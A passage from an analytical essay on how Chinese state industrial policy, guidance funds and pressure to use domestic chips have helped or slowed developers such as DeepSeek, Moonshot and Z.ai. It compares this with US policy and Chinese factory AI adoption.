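DeepSeek owes the least to industrial policy. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the American export controls. DeepSeek had no outside investors when it released R1. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the problem and that money never had been. Regulators also made business harder for his fund that year by tightening the rules on computerised trading.

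DeepSeek's lack of investors may have been an advantage, because it could spend its time on research without worrying about repayment demands or short investment periods. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if a company misses a target such as a date for listing its shares. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Guidance funds are supposed to invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang found that these clauses and officials' short terms often reduce that to three to five.

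Officials took an interest in DeepSeek after it had produced results. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on January 20, 2025, the day R1 came out, and President Xi Jinping the following month. Local governments and public hospitals then rushed to install DeepSeek's models. All of this helped spread the technology, but it came too late to help create R1.

Moonshot depended on private investors. Yang Zhilin started the company in 2023 with venture capital, and Alibaba soon put in about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36%. Part of Alibaba's investment reportedly came as credit for its cloud computers, so Moonshot also got subsidised computing, but from a private company that hoped to make a profit.

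Z.ai has the closest ties to the state, and state money clearly mattered to it. Researchers at Tsinghua, a public university in Beijing, founded the company as Zhipu in 2019. A fund backed by the national social security system invested in 2023. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put in about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million), equal to roughly 80% of what Z.ai spent on research and development in 2024.

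But it probably didn't change China's lag much. Among Chinese models with ECI scores in spring and summer 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never scored highest. If Z.ai had run out of money in 2025, China's best score would have been the same, unless other companies had learned something important from Z.ai's published work.

All three companies benefited from public education and research. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (Omaar, 2024) found that Tsinghua staff and graduates had founded four of China's leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments supported, built a huge language model called WuDao. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a co-founder of Zhipu, led the project, and Yang Zhilin also worked on it. Both had experience training large models before ChatGPT existed.

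The 2017 plan may also have increased the supply of engineers. In 2019 the education ministry approved the first large group of undergraduate degrees in AI, at 35 universities. The first students graduated in 2023, about when Chinese companies needed them. But China had strong computer science departments long before the plan, and many of these students would presumably have studied something similar without it.

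### What the planning costs

When Beijing names a priority, local governments and investors tend to pursue it too. By mid-2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush, Chinese companies had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Investors whom Wang cites say about 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed in the past two years, though many were probably tiny.

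The rush into data centres was also wasteful. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and later scrapped more than 100 of them. Many of the proposed sites were far from the western regions where national planners wanted them. If a tenth of China's AI chips sat in centres running at only 25% of capacity, the country would lose 7.5% of its compute, or about three weeks of progress. The real loss is probably smaller, because many of those chips were unsuitable for training a frontier model.

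Competition then cut the price of using a Chinese model over the internet by more than 90%. Customers of China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024, which is almost ten times the 2024 rate. If companies sold ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, their revenue did not grow, but they had to run far more computers. That left developers less money for research.

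Wang thinks Beijing tolerates some of this waste because it spreads technology quickly and leaves a few very competitive survivors. About 500 electric car companies started between 2015 and 2019, and some 400 later closed. One of the survivors, BYD, sold 38% more electric cars than Tesla in 2025. The comparison is less encouraging for AI models because Chinese AI companies can't get enough of the best chips to expand as the carmakers did, by building huge factories and lowering their costs.

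Pressure to buy Chinese chips could be the most expensive part of the policy. In late 2025 officials told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, Reuters reported, while some local governments cut the power bills of centres that complied. U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) also describes pressure from the leadership on AI companies to use domestic hardware. (The commission advises Congress.)

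State direction seems to have slowed DeepSeek. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after it released R1, but training kept failing and it went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek had hoped to release R1's successor in about May 2025, and its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that 11-month gap the chips caused.

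Beijing also turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington allowed in 2026. Another 500,000, for example, would have increased China's compute from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.2 million. That would have shortened the predicted lag by about two months, more than the benefit suggested above for state support. The chips would have cost about $15 billion, more than all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025. State money would matter much more if Beijing let companies spend it on foreign chips.

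Chinese officials may accept a delay now in exchange for a domestic industry that the US government can't cut off. This is a reasonable bet for a government planning for the 2030s, but it means state direction has probably slowed some of the country's best developers.

### Washington plans too

The American government mostly leaves AI investment to companies, but it also has an industrial policy. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research, slightly more than the $47.5 billion in the latest round of China's Big Fund. In August 2025 Washington took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The Pentagon has awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Energy Department is opening its scientific data and supercomputers to AI research under the Genesis Mission.

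The US government's direct spending on AI is fairly small. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, or $1.7 billion a year. Chinese guidance funds invested about ten times as much each year, though they bought shares they can later sell. President Trump also backed Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. The partners planned to invest up to $500 billion, most of it private money.

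According to an article in American Affairs, China regulates algorithms but helps companies build data centres, while the United States does nearly the opposite, hesitating to regulate models but making construction difficult. Because each government both helps and hinders developers, comparing only subsidies exaggerates China's advantage.

### Is coordination more useful in factories?

Chinese planners care at least as much about using AI as about having the best model. Kyle Chan, the RAND study's lead author, told a House committee that they were not aiming for artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). Two analysts quoted in Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) urged the United States to put as much effort into adopting AI as into pursuing artificial general intelligence.

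A government can probably do more to help factories adopt AI than to help start-ups build frontier models. A factory that wants to use AI needs data from its machines, software that works with its equipment, and evidence that the investment will pay off. Ministries can set common standards, and state-owned companies can adopt AI first and publish what they learn. This help is less useful to a start-up working on a frontier model, which mainly needs good researchers and chips.

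China Innovation Watch reports an estimate by the research company IDC that the share of Chinese industrial companies using AI or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The state planning agency cited the figure in August 2025, four months before the year ended. Such a fast rise may partly reflect a looser definition of use. The figure also wouldn't put China ahead, since 88% of organisations worldwide said in surveys that they used AI in 2025, although those surveys covered different kinds of companies.

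Moving from a trial to regular use seems to have become easier. Zhang (2026), in *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*, reports a study by the consultancy Accenture in which 88% of Chinese companies that had tested AI went beyond trials, up from 46% a year earlier. Very few got a significant financial benefit. McKinsey's head in China said in Caixin's *McKinsey's China Chief Explains Why Some Businesses Haven't Reaped the Benefits* (2026) that Chinese companies were the most active in adopting AI but struggled to turn it into value. The problem extends beyond China, since only 40% of companies worldwide reported financial returns.

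China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, up from 51.1% the year before, according to Stanford HAI. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little or no AI, and China would buy a lot of them anyway because it has so many factories. But they give Chinese companies plenty of machines to improve with AI.

*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, makes the strongest case that using AI in industry will eventually help Chinese models as well. It argues that cheap open models spread through factories and warehouses, where they produce real-world data that developers can use to build better systems. The argument is convincing for robots, which have to learn how objects move and break. It is weaker for the mathematics, coding and hacking tests on which Chinese models are furthest behind, and nobody has measured how much factory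 data improves a general-purpose model.

An article in China Leadership Monitor presents evidence that China faces serious barriers to spreading AI across many industries. Money is one of them. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a hospital needs months or years of work to fit a chatbot to its procedures, its other software and the law. Few Chinese investors will wait that long. The AI Plus policy promises more long-term investment, but officials will still change jobs every three to five years.

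The manufacturing plan's targets may make this worse, because they reward what is easy to count. A ministry can meet the target of 1,000 model companies simply by choosing them, and developers can produce 1,000 industrial agents that hardly anyone uses. A better test would be whether factories that adopt AI make more goods or have fewer breakdowns than similar factories that don't.
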